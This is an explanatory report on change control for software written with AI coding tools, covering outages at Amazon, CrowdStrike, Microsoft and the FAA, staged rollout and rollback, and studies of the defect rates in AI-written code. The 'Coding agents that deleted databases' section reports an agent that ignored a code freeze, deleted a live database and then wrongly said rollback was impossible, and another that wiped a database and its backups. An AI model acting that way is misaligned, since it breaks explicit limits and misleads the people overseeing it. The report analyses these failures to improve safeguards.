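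Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), which it called a user error that could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon had also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

The two accounts are fairly consistent. Someone gave the engineer too much access, and the agent then used that access destructively. Amazon is right that a person could have done the same, but the agent's choice of action was still part of what went wrong. Reviewing AI-written code would not have helped, because the agent was acting on a live system. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which applies to both people and agents.

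Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the newspaper that an older tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage. The newspaper quoted Amazon as saying that "in both instances, this was user error", but Amazon later called the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false". Both accounts could be accurate if there was a second incident that affected no cloud service. Amazon had said that it did not affect a customer-facing service.

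### The March 2026 outages at Amazon's shop

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The incident reportedly caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. On March 5, the site and app failed for nearly six hours, and many customers could not check out or see prices. That outage, which Amazon attributed to a software deployment, reportedly led to another 6.3 million lost orders.

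On the 10th, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note for the weekly meeting where Amazon's retail technology teams review outages. The note mentioned a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, reportedly added that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

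Amazon disputed the report within days. The table separates its position from the leaked material.

| Point | What Amazon states | What the leaked documents reportedly contain |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the outages | One incident involved an AI tool, and its cause was unrelated to AI | AI-assisted changes as one factor in a trend over several months |
| AI-written code | None of the incidents involved it | A reference to AI-assisted changes, without naming particular incidents |
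| Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no such requirement | A requirement for junior and mid-level engineers |

The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different things. Amazon's denial covers a few outages from a single week, while *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says the note covered a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025. An AI-assisted change can also mean that a person wrote every line after asking a model for advice. Roytburg adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or somebody may have corrected a mistake, and outsiders can't tell which.

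Accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *'Proceed with caution'*) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Perhaps Treadwell proposed the rule and Amazon never adopted it, but nobody has confirmed this. Later accounts don't add independent evidence. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for instance, presents extra senior reviews as Amazon's response to the outages, although the company had denied introducing them.

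Amazon's account of the one AI-related incident also deserves some scepticism. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI because its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. That explains why the damage was so large, but the bad advice still came from an AI tool. A rule limited to AI-written code would not have covered this incident, but a check on the change itself might have stopped it.

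### The 90-day reset

The leaked documents also described a broader measure, under which Amazon would tighten its controls for 90 days on about 335 "Tier-1" systems. These systems directly affect shopping, including ordering and payments. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deployment, according to NDTV, which cited Business Insider. Canadian Occupational Safety adds that they had to get additional approvals, document their changes in an internal tool and follow automated reliability checks. Treadwell reportedly said the purpose was to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop.

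According to the reports, whether the reset covered a change depended on the importance of the system. A change to a payment system needed two reviews even if an engineer had typed every line, while an AI-written change to a minor internal tool was not covered. Aviation similarly requires more work where the possible harm is greater, although Amazon was presumably protecting orders and revenue, not lives. This approach also spares engineers from deciding how much help from a model makes a change "AI-assisted", which the disputed sign-off rule would have required. The reports date from the start of the reset, so they don't show whether it reduced outages.

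Amazon has since taken a similar position on how it judges its engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo telling staff that long-term outcomes matter more than which tools they use. The memo acknowledged that some teams had instead measured AI use or the number of code changes, and that making these measures targets could do harm. The Financial Times had reported in February that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Such targets can undermine change control because they reward engineers for sending reviewers more changes, useful or not.

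### Do outside approvals prevent failures?

Adding approvers does not necessarily make changes safer. DORA, a Google research group that studies how organisations deliver software, surveyed about 1,000 people in 2019. Those who needed an outside committee or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the slowest and least reliable performers. DORA found no evidence that these formal approvals were associated with a lower share of failed changes.

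One explanation is that waiting for approval makes teams release changes in large batches. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of a defect and a committee meets once a week. A team that makes 25 changes a week then has a 40% chance of at least one defect in each batch. If coding agents triple the number of changes, the chance rises to 78%, and engineers must search 75 changes to find a defect. DORA recommended that colleagues review each change during development, with automated tests to catch problems early.

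The reported reset meets this standard better than the disputed sign-off rule. Two reviewers can be colleagues who know the code, and an automated check takes little time. A senior engineer who must sign off every AI-assisted change from a large team could easily become the kind of distant approver DORA criticised.

The survey, however, relied on people's reports about their own organisations, and it can't establish that approvals caused the poor results. Organisations often add approvals after a run of failures, as Amazon reportedly did, which would make approvals look ineffective even if they helped. The survey also predates coding agents.

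It is even weaker evidence about safety-critical work, because it counted failed changes without weighting them by harm. If an outside approver reduced the chance of a deadly fault from one in 10,000 changes to one in 100,000, the expected number over 1,000 changes would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. If 100 of those changes caused ordinary failures, nobody would notice the improvement in the failure rate, but it could be enough to justify the approval.

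Unlike a committee that hears a short summary of each change, an aviation authority can examine the requirements, test results and impact analysis, and the manufacturer's own engineers have already reviewed the code in detail. A web firm can limit the damage from a bad approval with a staged rollout, but an aircraft manufacturer cannot test a flight-control fix on passengers.

DORA's point about delay does still apply. If each approval is expensive, a manufacturer has a reason to save up fixes, leaving known faults in service longer. If the fault is a security flaw in a pump or a weapon, attackers have more time to exploit it. The FDA's exemption for changes that only strengthen cybersecurity and the military's continuous ATO both reduce that delay. They make sense where a slow fix is more dangerous than a mistaken one, which is less likely with flight controls.

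Whether an outside approver is worth the delay depends on how often it finds faults that the company's own reviewers missed. Regulators could measure this by recording how often their questions lead a manufacturer to change its software. They could also track whether that rate falls as AI tools give them more evidence to read.

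## Rollout, containment and withdrawal

Some faults get past every reviewer, test and approver, so organisations also limit how many people a faulty change can reach and plan how to withdraw it. This lowers the share of users exposed in the expected-harm formula. It works for changes by people and by AI models, but only if engineers notice the fault early, the fault stays inside the group that received the change, and its damage is reversible.

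### Stages, flags and rollback

During a staged rollout, monitoring software compares the users who have the new version with a similar group who still have the old one. This shows faults in the new version more clearly than the error rate for the whole service. If every user in a 1% group gets an error page, the overall error rate rises by just one percentage point, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. Comparing the groups would show an error rate of 100% among users with the new version and almost zero among the others.

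A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without installing a new version. The clinic's supplier could install its new reminder code everywhere with the flag off, then turn it on for 1% of patients. If those patients complain, the supplier can turn the flag off within seconds. Without a flag, the supplier would have to reinstall the previous version, which takes longer and removes every other change in the same release.

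Rollback restores the previous version of a program but cannot undo what the new version has already done. For example, it cannot recall a reminder that woke a patient at three in the morning. If the new version saved appointment times in a new format, the old version may misread them, so rolling back could cause a second failure. Careful teams first release a version that can read both formats, and only later start saving in the new one. A coding agent asked to make the whole change in one request may combine these steps, so reviewers should check for this.

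Suppose a service has a million active users, and a new version fails for everyone who receives it. The firm releases it to 1% of users, then 10%, then 100%. Engineers notice the fault one hour after the first users get the new version and restore the old one immediately. The damage depends on how long the firm waits at each stage.

| Wait at each stage | Users affected | Equivalent outage for all users | Share of a 43-minute error budget |
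|---|---|---|---|
| No stages: everyone at once | 1,000,000 | 60 minutes | 139% |
| 20 minutes | 1,000,000 | 22 minutes | 51% |
| 30 minutes | 100,000 | 3.3 minutes | 8% |
| More than an hour | 10,000 | 0.6 minutes | 1.4% |

With 20-minute stages, the fault reaches everybody before anyone notices it. Each stage therefore has to last longer than it takes to detect a fault, so a firm that wants to release faster has to find faults sooner.

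The fault in the example is also the easiest kind to catch. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 would affect one person in the 1% group on average, with a 37% chance of affecting nobody. Even in the 10% group, only about ten people would encounter it, and their complaints might not stand out. Other faults appear only on a particular date, or under a heavier load than the service has during the rollout.

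### How an error budget stops releases

A failed release leaves less of the error budget for the next one, as the last column of the table shows. A failed all-at-once release exceeds the monthly budget of a 99.9% service within an hour, while the release with the longest stages could fail 72 times before using it up. Under an example policy that Google has published, a team that has used up its budget for the past four weeks stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

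This rule doesn't require anyone to establish who wrote the code. A team whose coding agent keeps breaking the service will use up its error budget and have to stop releasing, but if the agent's changes rarely cause failures, the team can keep releasing as fast as it likes.

But an error budget triggers action only after failures have affected users. It also covers only the failures that the firm measures. The usual measure is availability, and a service that shows one customer's private contacts to another still counts as available. Like slow approvals, a release freeze makes finished changes pile up into large batches.

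### CrowdStrike's update

On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once. CrowdStrike's program runs deep inside the operating system to detect attacks. The update was a data file that described suspicious behaviour, not a new version of the program. It made the program check a 21st input when the program supplied only 20, so the program read memory it should not have and crashed Windows.

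CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again at each restart before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, one at a time. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

A 1% stage would have limited the crashes to roughly 85,000 computers, and a fault that crashes computers within minutes is easy to notice. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but neither protection covered the data files. An automated checker examined those files, but an error in the checker let the faulty one through. Change control that covers only source code can therefore miss equally dangerous changes to data or settings files, which an AI model can write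 as easily as a program.

CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry, since these files protect customers against new kinds of attack. Pausing a release at 1% for an hour leaves the other 99% exposed for an hour longer. After the crash, CrowdStrike accepted that delay, began releasing the data files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

CrowdStrike's release process carried a much higher risk of failure than the hospitals and airlines could tolerate. A vendor of general-purpose software may not know which of its customers' computers schedule surgery. It therefore has to either release every change as carefully as its most vulnerable customers need, or let those customers delay an update and try it on a few machines first.

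### The dormant Microsoft fault

Microsoft had staged rollout, feature flags and rollback when its cloud office services failed on 12 November 2026. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises Microsoft's preliminary report on the failure. In July, the company had released a fix for the gateway servers that connect users to services such as Outlook. The fix contained a bug that could make a server lock up under a certain kind of load, but that load did not occur for more than three months.

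Greenbaum (2026), in *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage*, gives a shorter dormant period of several weeks, which doesn't fit a July release. But the account, based on a post by the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, helps explain why nobody noticed the bug. It stayed dormant under normal loads, particularly on test machines with weaker components, and appeared when the load rose on newer servers with more processor cores.

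On 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason. Microsoft Teams then switched its traffic to the gateway, a routine move, and the busiest hours of the American working day began. As servers locked up, the traffic-management system moved their users to the servers that still worked, which overloaded those too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding.

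A modest loss of servers, combined with extra traffic, can overload the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 servers share work that 70 could handle at full capacity. If 14 are out of service, the other 86 run at about 81% of capacity. Extra traffic worth 15 servers takes them to 99%. If two more then lock up, the remaining 84 must do the work of 85, and every further failure makes the overload worse. Moving users away from a broken server is sensible when only one breaks, but here it spread the failure because all the servers had the same bug.

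The impact lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarises Microsoft's final report. A complete outage for those 23 hours and 50 minutes would have used up 33 months of error budget at a 99.9% target. The actual severity varied by region and by how people connected.

Woodruff explains that rollback, staged release and feature flags did not help because the change was months old. Engineers usually suspect the most recent change, which was not the cause here. Even after identifying an old change, a firm may not be able to return to the version before it without losing months of later repairs. A staged rollout tests a change only under the conditions present during the rollout. Microsoft would have had to overload its newest servers on purpose to find this bug in July. Separate gateways for Teams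 and Exchange, its email service, might have contained the failure even if nobody had found the bug.

Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Woodruff infers that people wrote the faulty code, but Microsoft's statement covers only agents, so it is still unclear who or what wrote the July fix. Who or what wrote it made no difference to the containment. Microsoft's remaining repairs run into 2027, and 365Fanatic notes that some have no date yet.

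### Aircraft, implants and weapons

A staged rollout uses its first users to find out whether a change works. This is acceptable if the worst outcome is an hour without a photo app. If 6,000 airliners received new flight-control software this way, a first stage of 1% would be 60 aircraft. With 150 passengers on each, 9,000 people would be taking part in the test, and a rollback could not undo a crash. A year without a catastrophic failure would also be weak evidence of safety, because 60 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would log only 180,000 hours, and showing that such failures are rare enough would take billions.

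Flight testing replaces the first stage of a rollout. Test pilots fly a few instrumented aircraft without passengers, starting with gentle manoeuvres and moving step by step towards the aircraft's limits. As in a staged rollout, exposure grows gradually, but the people exposed have agreed to the risk and know what to watch for. The manufacturer does most of its verification beforehand, so flight tests should confirm that the software works and rarely reveal surprises.

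Updating an implant's software can itself endanger the patient. In 2017, Abbott released new software to fix a security weakness in pacemakers that about 465,000 Americans had. Each patient had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. In the manufacturer's earlier experience, 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely after an update. At that rate, about 14 of the 465,000 pacemakers would fail, so the FDA advised doctors and patients to discuss whether the update was worth the risk. Correcting a bad pacemaker update would require another visit and carry the same risk again, whereas a web firm can replace a bad fix an hour later.

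Armed forces use limited fielding, which means restricting new equipment to a few units or a few purposes before general use. From July 2024, for example, the Pentagon accepted F-35 fighters whose new software was not ready for combat, and used them for training.

Software corrections can also be hard to deliver to weapons. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army's Patriot missile system lost accuracy the longer it ran, because of a small error in how its software measured time. On 25 February, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for about 100 hours failed to track an incoming missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The Army's corrected software reached the base the next day. Restarting the system would have reset the error. The Army had warned users about very long running times but had not told them how long was too long.

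### Recalls and airworthiness directives

Regulated sectors withdraw or correct faulty products already in use through a recall or an official order. The FDA also counts correcting a device in place as a recall, so a software update can be a recall even if no patient returns a device. The manufacturer usually starts the recall, and the FDA classifies it by how likely the fault is to cause serious harm. In aviation, the authority issues a legally binding order called an airworthiness directive when an unsafe condition in one aircraft is likely to exist in others of the same design. The directive states what operators must do and by when.

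The Airbus A320 shows how fast this can be. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the crew, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent software version. On 28 November it announced that about 6,000 aircraft might need a correction. The same day, an EASA emergency directive required airlines to fix affected aircraft before carrying passengers again.

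To correct most of the aircraft, technicians had to load the previous software version on each one, which took a few hours. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the correction.

The aviation industry can therefore roll back software across a whole fleet in a weekend. This was possible partly because the older version was already approved and had a long record in service, so nobody had to write and certify new code in a hurry. A manufacturer that let a coding agent rebuild large parts of a program at each release would need to keep the last approved version ready to load and compatible with the current hardware.

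The slow part was the four weeks between the flight and the directive, when the aircraft stayed in service. A web firm that notices a fault after an hour can often roll back first and look for the cause later. An aviation authority needs some evidence of a shared cause before it orders thousands of aircraft out of service, and a single event provides little. Going back to older software can also restore faults that the newer version had fixed, so it isn't necessarily safer.

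### The FAA ground stop

The FAA's telecommunications network carries radar data and radio conversations between air traffic control facilities. The contractor L3Harris has run it since 2002. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, part of the network became unstable, and the agency stopped departures nationwide "out of an abundance of caution" (FAA, *Nationwide Ground Stop*).

Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) gives the FAA's figures. The trouble affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. Roughly 1,000 connection attempts were arriving every four to five seconds, a modest load for a large website but enough to destabilise the FAA's ageing equipment. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, although the agency cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them. The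 Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) puts the number of affected passengers at 1.5 million.

The FAA traced the flood to a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris had been installing a new router, and possibly to a radar site in Texas. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change of one circuit from copper to fibre. It has asked a router manufacturer for a software change.

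Officials put more of the blame on the installation. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that FAA head Bryan Bedford called a "bad installation" the preliminary root cause at a House hearing on 1 December. The new router could not configure itself properly because the main fibre line had a fault. According to Focal News' *FAA Chief* (2026), Bedford said the technician did not know about the fault and forced the installation through, which started the flood on a backup copper line.

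The next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and monitored the network inadequately. He also admitted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) adds that the department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, including its testing before deployment. L3Harris welcomed the investigation.

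Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new device, says that it "performed exactly as it was configured", according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. These accounts are partly compatible, because a device can follow its settings exactly and still send messages that an older neighbouring device cannot handle. Bedford also described a design flaw that nobody noticed until three elements coincided.

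L3Harris was replacing the routers site by site, much like a staged rollout, and officials said that 68 similar installations had gone well. But if one installation in 100 caused a flood, there would still be about a 50% chance of 68 good installations in a row, and replacing all of the FAA's roughly 2,000 routers would cause about 20 floods. The stages also failed to contain the fault. A bad release to 1% of a website's users normally harms only those users, but one router in Arkansas could disturb centres across the country. A staged rollout limits harm only if something stops a fault from spreading beyond the sites already changed, such as a cap on how many messages one site may send.

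The backup was not independent either. Focal News reported that controllers had trouble on both primary and backup lines. The FAA does have backup radios, and Scribner (2026) reports in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* that switching to one seldom takes more than a minute. That helps when a single frequency fails, but a second line gives little protection against a flood in the network that both lines belong to.

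Withdrawal worked better once engineers had found the source. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from the two sites. The FAA then paused new installations and, on more than 60 other routers, turned off the function that had caused the flood, much as a web firm would turn off a feature flag. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* had found no announcement as of 2 December that installations had resumed. Faster detection would have shortened the stop, and installing at night rather than on a Friday afternoon would have disrupted fewer flights.

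The ground stop was a form of containment. To protect the people using the service, the FAA halted all departures except exempt flights, such as medical and law-enforcement ones, while the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Stopping departures is the safe response for air traffic control, whereas a web firm treats an outage as the harm to avoid. A pacemaker has no equivalent safe response, because the patient may not survive if it stops.

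*FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that investigators of the failure had found no evidence of AI-related interference by that evening, though their work continued. Duffy also ruled out SMART, an AI tool that gives controllers recommendations, as the cause because it is not connected to the main air traffic systems.

### Coding agents that deleted databases

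A coding agent with access to live systems can do damage before any of these measures apply. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

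Woodruff describes a second case, from April 2026, in which an agent deleted a startup's production database and all its volume backups with a single command to the hosting service. No staged rollout could have limited the deletion, because there was only one database. It took nine seconds, so an engineer watching the screen might not have reacted in time.

Each agent had permission to delete data that it had no need to delete. In the April case, the same command could also delete the backups, so they were not independent of the database, just as the FAA's backup lines were not independent of its network. It is safer to give the agent a copy of the data, keep backups under a separate account that the agent cannot use, and have the hosting service wait several days before erasing anything permanently. After the July deletion, Replit began automatically separating development databases from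 production ones.

As with Amazon's Cost Explorer interruption, a person with the same access could have done the same damage. But a firm can often rely on employees to respect a freeze, because they understand why it exists and would have to answer for breaking it. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and the agent did not follow it. The system has to enforce a freeze on an agent, for example by removing its permission to write to the database. An organisation that gives an agent a human engineer's access, on the grounds that the work is the same, loses the protection of employees' restraint, which it may never have written down.

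### Why these cases cannot give failure rates

All of these cases became public because something went badly wrong. They can show how a safeguard failed, but not how often AI-written or human-written changes fail. Calculating a failure rate would also require counting the changes that caused no trouble, which nobody reports.

Suppose investigators traced 30 of 100 serious outages to AI-written changes. If AI had written 20% of all changes, its changes would be about 1.7 times as likely as other changes to cause an outage. If AI had written half of all changes, its changes would be less than half as likely as others to cause one. Judging whether AI-written changes are riskier therefore requires knowing AI's share of all changes as well as its share of outages.

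The same problem affects larger collections. Woodruff cites a tracker that lists 63 major outages at four cloud companies since 2020, including 19 this year, and reports that the vast majority began with a change. This is a good reason to control changes carefully. But the companies also make enormous numbers of changes that cause no outage, and the list doesn't separate the changes behind the outages by author.

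Publicity distorts the sample further. An agent that erases a company's data in nine seconds makes a better story than an administrator who does it by mistake, so reporters may cover a larger share of agents' failures. Companies' accounts may also be biased in either direction, because a company that sells AI tools may prefer to blame the user and one with poor controls may prefer to blame the tool. A fair comparison would follow AI-written and human-written changes of similar size and difficulty through the same checks, and count successes as well as failures.

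## Defect rates and the limits of human review

Published measurements fall short of that comparison. Most come from firms that sell tools for checking or managing code, and most compare teams or periods instead of tracking individual changes written by people and by AI models. They can still give a rough idea of how much quality differs and whether reviewers can keep up with the extra code.

### DORA's surveys and academic studies

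DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July of that year. Those who used, relied on and trusted AI more reported higher throughput (more changes reaching users, and sooner) but also more instability (more releases that needed urgent repair and more unplanned releases after incidents). In the 2024 survey, AI use was associated with lower throughput and more instability, so teams seem to have learned to release AI-assisted work faster but not more safely.

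The estimated effects are all about 0.2 standard deviations or smaller. An effect of 0.2 would move a typical team from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. DORA also tested whether faster repairs make up for the extra failures and found no evidence that they do.

These are associations between people's answers, and people can misjudge their own work. DORA cites an experiment by the research organisation METR in which AI tools slowed developers by 19%, yet the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient. Google, DORA's parent company, sells AI coding tools, and DORA's *Sponsors* page lists Swarmia, which sells engineering analytics.

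DORA does not appear to have repeated the survey in 2026, and Waydev, another analytics vendor, describes the annual survey as paused. DORA instead published *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), which uses largely the 2025 research to help firms estimate their return on AI tools. The report's sample calculation assumes that the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6% after a firm adopts AI, as InfoQ (2026) reports.

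Independent academic studies have similar findings. Chen and Stratton, mentioned earlier, found longer reviews and more revisions after firms adopted coding agents. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that did not. After projects adopted Cursor, their output rose sharply but only briefly, while warnings from an automated code checker rose by about 30% and stayed high.

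### CodeRabbit's and Faros's figures

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI tool for reviewing code, examined 470 open-source pull requests in its widely repeated *Our new report* (2025). It counted 10.83 issues per pull request in the 320 that an AI had co-authored, about 1.7 times the 6.45 in the 150 that it took to be human work. Critical and major issues were 1.4 to 1.7 times as common in the AI group.

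CodeRabbit could not confirm who wrote each change, so it counted pull requests without signs of AI co-authorship as human. This may hide part of the difference between AI-assisted and human code. If a fifth of the "human" pull requests were really AI-assisted and averaged 10.83 issues, the rest would average about 5.4, and the true ratio of AI-assisted to human issues per pull request would be 2.0.

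Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports a far more alarming result, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request from each team's two quarters of lowest AI use to its two quarters of highest use. Faros, which sells software for measuring and managing AI-assisted development, used two years of records from 22,000 developers. The tools included Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but agents had opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own.

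Faros took the increase to mean that the probability of a change causing an incident had more than tripled. But incidents per request is a ratio, not a probability, because one faulty change can cause several incidents.

The number also conflicts with others in the same study. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%. If incidents per request more than tripled at the same time, the number of requests must have fallen by more than half. But merged requests per developer rose by 16.2%, so the figures can't all describe the same teams in the same way. Faros published any statistically significant result for which it had data from at least six companies, so different results may come from different companies.

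Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) gives newer figures, covering the latest 12 months. The last two rows below adjust incidents and bugs for growth in pull request size.

| Change as AI use increased | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |
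| Incidents per changed line (derived) | +127% | −33% |
| Bugs per changed line (derived) | −15% | −16% |

If the August figures share one base, the number of pull requests nearly doubled, which accounts for most of the rise in monthly incidents, and incidents per changed line fell by a third. The March figures don't share one base, so the August ones may not either, and the derived rows are rough. But they show that the same records can support opposite claims about the quality of AI-written code.

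CodeRabbit cites another estimate, a 23.5% rise in incidents per pull request, which ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* attributes to a report by Cortex. Estimates of the rise in this ratio range from 14.5% to 242.7%.

Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, finds the overall direction credible because organisations with competing commercial interests agree on it. However, firms that sell tools for controlling AI-written code all benefit if customers believe it needs controlling. People also introduce errors when they repeat the numbers. Osmani describes a defect rate that rose "from 9% to 54%", but 9% and 54% are the increases in bugs per developer that Faros reported in two separate studies.

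### What the comparisons leave out

Developers choose which work to give to a model. Its results will look better than they would on average work if that work is routine, and worse if developers use it to change parts of a program they don't know well, which Faros suggests is happening. The handwritten changes used for comparison are also becoming less typical. DX's *AI in engineering*, a podcast from another vendor, puts AI-authored code at more than half of merged code, so the remaining handwritten changes may be unusually trivial or difficult.

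The size of the changes could explain most of CodeRabbit's result, because longer changes tend to contain more mistakes. If CodeRabbit's AI pull requests were 51% longer than the human ones, matching the growth that Faros measured in March, the gap in mistakes per line would be only about 11%. A large change can still be more dangerous than several small ones, since its parts may interact and engineers have more code to search when it fails.

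A tool can report an issue that never causes a failure in use. CodeRabbit found formatting problems 2.66 times as often in AI-written pull requests as in human-written ones, but users would never notice them. Faros ran an AI reviewer on 28 merged changes that people had already approved, and it reported critical findings in all 28. Either the human reviewers missed a critical fault every time, or the tool labels too many findings critical. Counting how many of the 28 changes later failed would help show which is true.

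Review also removes some faulty code before it can do harm. Dev Interrupted's *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* (2026) presents data from LinearB, which sells engineering analytics. According to baeseokjae's *LinearB 2026 Engineering Benchmarks*, the sample contained 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 organisations in 2025. The lower merge rate for AI-assisted requests could mean that the code is worse, or that people start and abandon more experiments when code takes little effort to produce. Either way, defects in an unmerged request never reach users.

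### Security flaws and coding rules

CodeRabbit found security issues to be "up to" 2.74 times as common in AI requests, but Dubach repeats the number as though it covered security vulnerabilities in general. Dubach also reports that Veracode, which sells security testing, tried more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks. About 45% of the code contained a flaw from the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of serious security risks in web applications. There are no human results on the same tasks, so we can't tell whether people would have done better, but the result is a good reason to check a model's code before releasing it. Average defect rates matter less for security, because an attacker can search for a single flaw that ordinary users would never trigger.

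An early test for safety-critical work used MISRA C++, a set of rules for writing safer C++ code. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five free chatbots to write checksum routines, which detect corrupted data, and told them to comply fully with MISRA. An automated checker found violations in every chatbot's code, ranging from 13 in DeepSeek's, which also failed to compile, to 67 in Meta AI's.

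The totals make the code look worse than it was. Of ChatGPT's 18 violations, 12 were on a single line of test data, and only one breach of a mandatory rule was in the checksum routines. ChatGPT fixed that breach when Umer pointed it out. The study used a single prompt and no human programmers, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

A current coding agent can run the rule checker and correct its code until no violations remain, so first-draft violations matter less than they did. But code can follow every MISRA rule and still contain a timeout that the model made up. In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, Majors (2026), co-founder of the monitoring company Honeycomb, considers that AI-written code has become about as good as the median engineer's, at least for common patterns, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. This is an experienced engineer's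 judgement, not a measurement, and flight control may not be a common pattern.

### A team of eight

Even if AI-written code is no worse per line, reviewers may have too much of it to read. Suppose eight engineers each spend 20 hours a week writing 800 lines of code and four hours reviewing colleagues' work. AI tools then triple the number of lines each engineer writes per hour.

| Illustrative case | Lines per week | Review hours | Lines reviewed per hour | Time per line |
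|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6,400 | 32 | 200 | 18 seconds |
| Triple output, same review hours | 19,200 | 32 | 600 | 6 seconds |
| Triple output, same review pace | 19,200 | 96 | 200 | 18 seconds |
| Same total hours, same review pace | 14,400 | 72 | 200 | 18 seconds |

Suppose also that the engineers' code and the model's code both contain five defects per 1,000 lines, and that reviewers catch 55% of them at the original pace but only 30% at the faster one. Before AI, about 14 defects a week get past review. With triple the output and the same review hours, about 67 do, nearly five times as many. The larger volume alone would have tripled the number, and hurried reviews account for the rest.

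The team can avoid this, as the last row shows, if each engineer moves five hours a week from writing to reviewing. It then still produces 2.25 times as much code as before and reads it as carefully. Keeping review hours fixed is therefore a choice, and an easy one to make when managers measure output and nobody measures how carefully people read.

### Review speed and understanding

Research from before AI coding tools supports the idea that hurried reviewers miss more defects. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had recorded how fast they reviewed their own work. Slower reviews removed a larger share of defects, even after allowing for the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews found more than half of the defects but still missed many.

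A 2006 study by SmartBear, a review-tool vendor, of 2,500 reviews at Cisco found that reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per line than average. The hypothetical team reads 600 lines an hour, well above that rate. Neither study establishes the limit for AI-written code, which may be easier to read because it is tidy or harder to check because its mistakes look plausible.

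Faros's March data suggest that reviews are taking longer without becoming more thorough. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, but this includes time when nobody was reading. Comments per pull request rose by 25% while the size of the requests rose by 51%, so comments per line fell by about 17%. AI tools also went from reviewing none of the requests to reviewing a quarter of them, so human comments per line may have fallen further.

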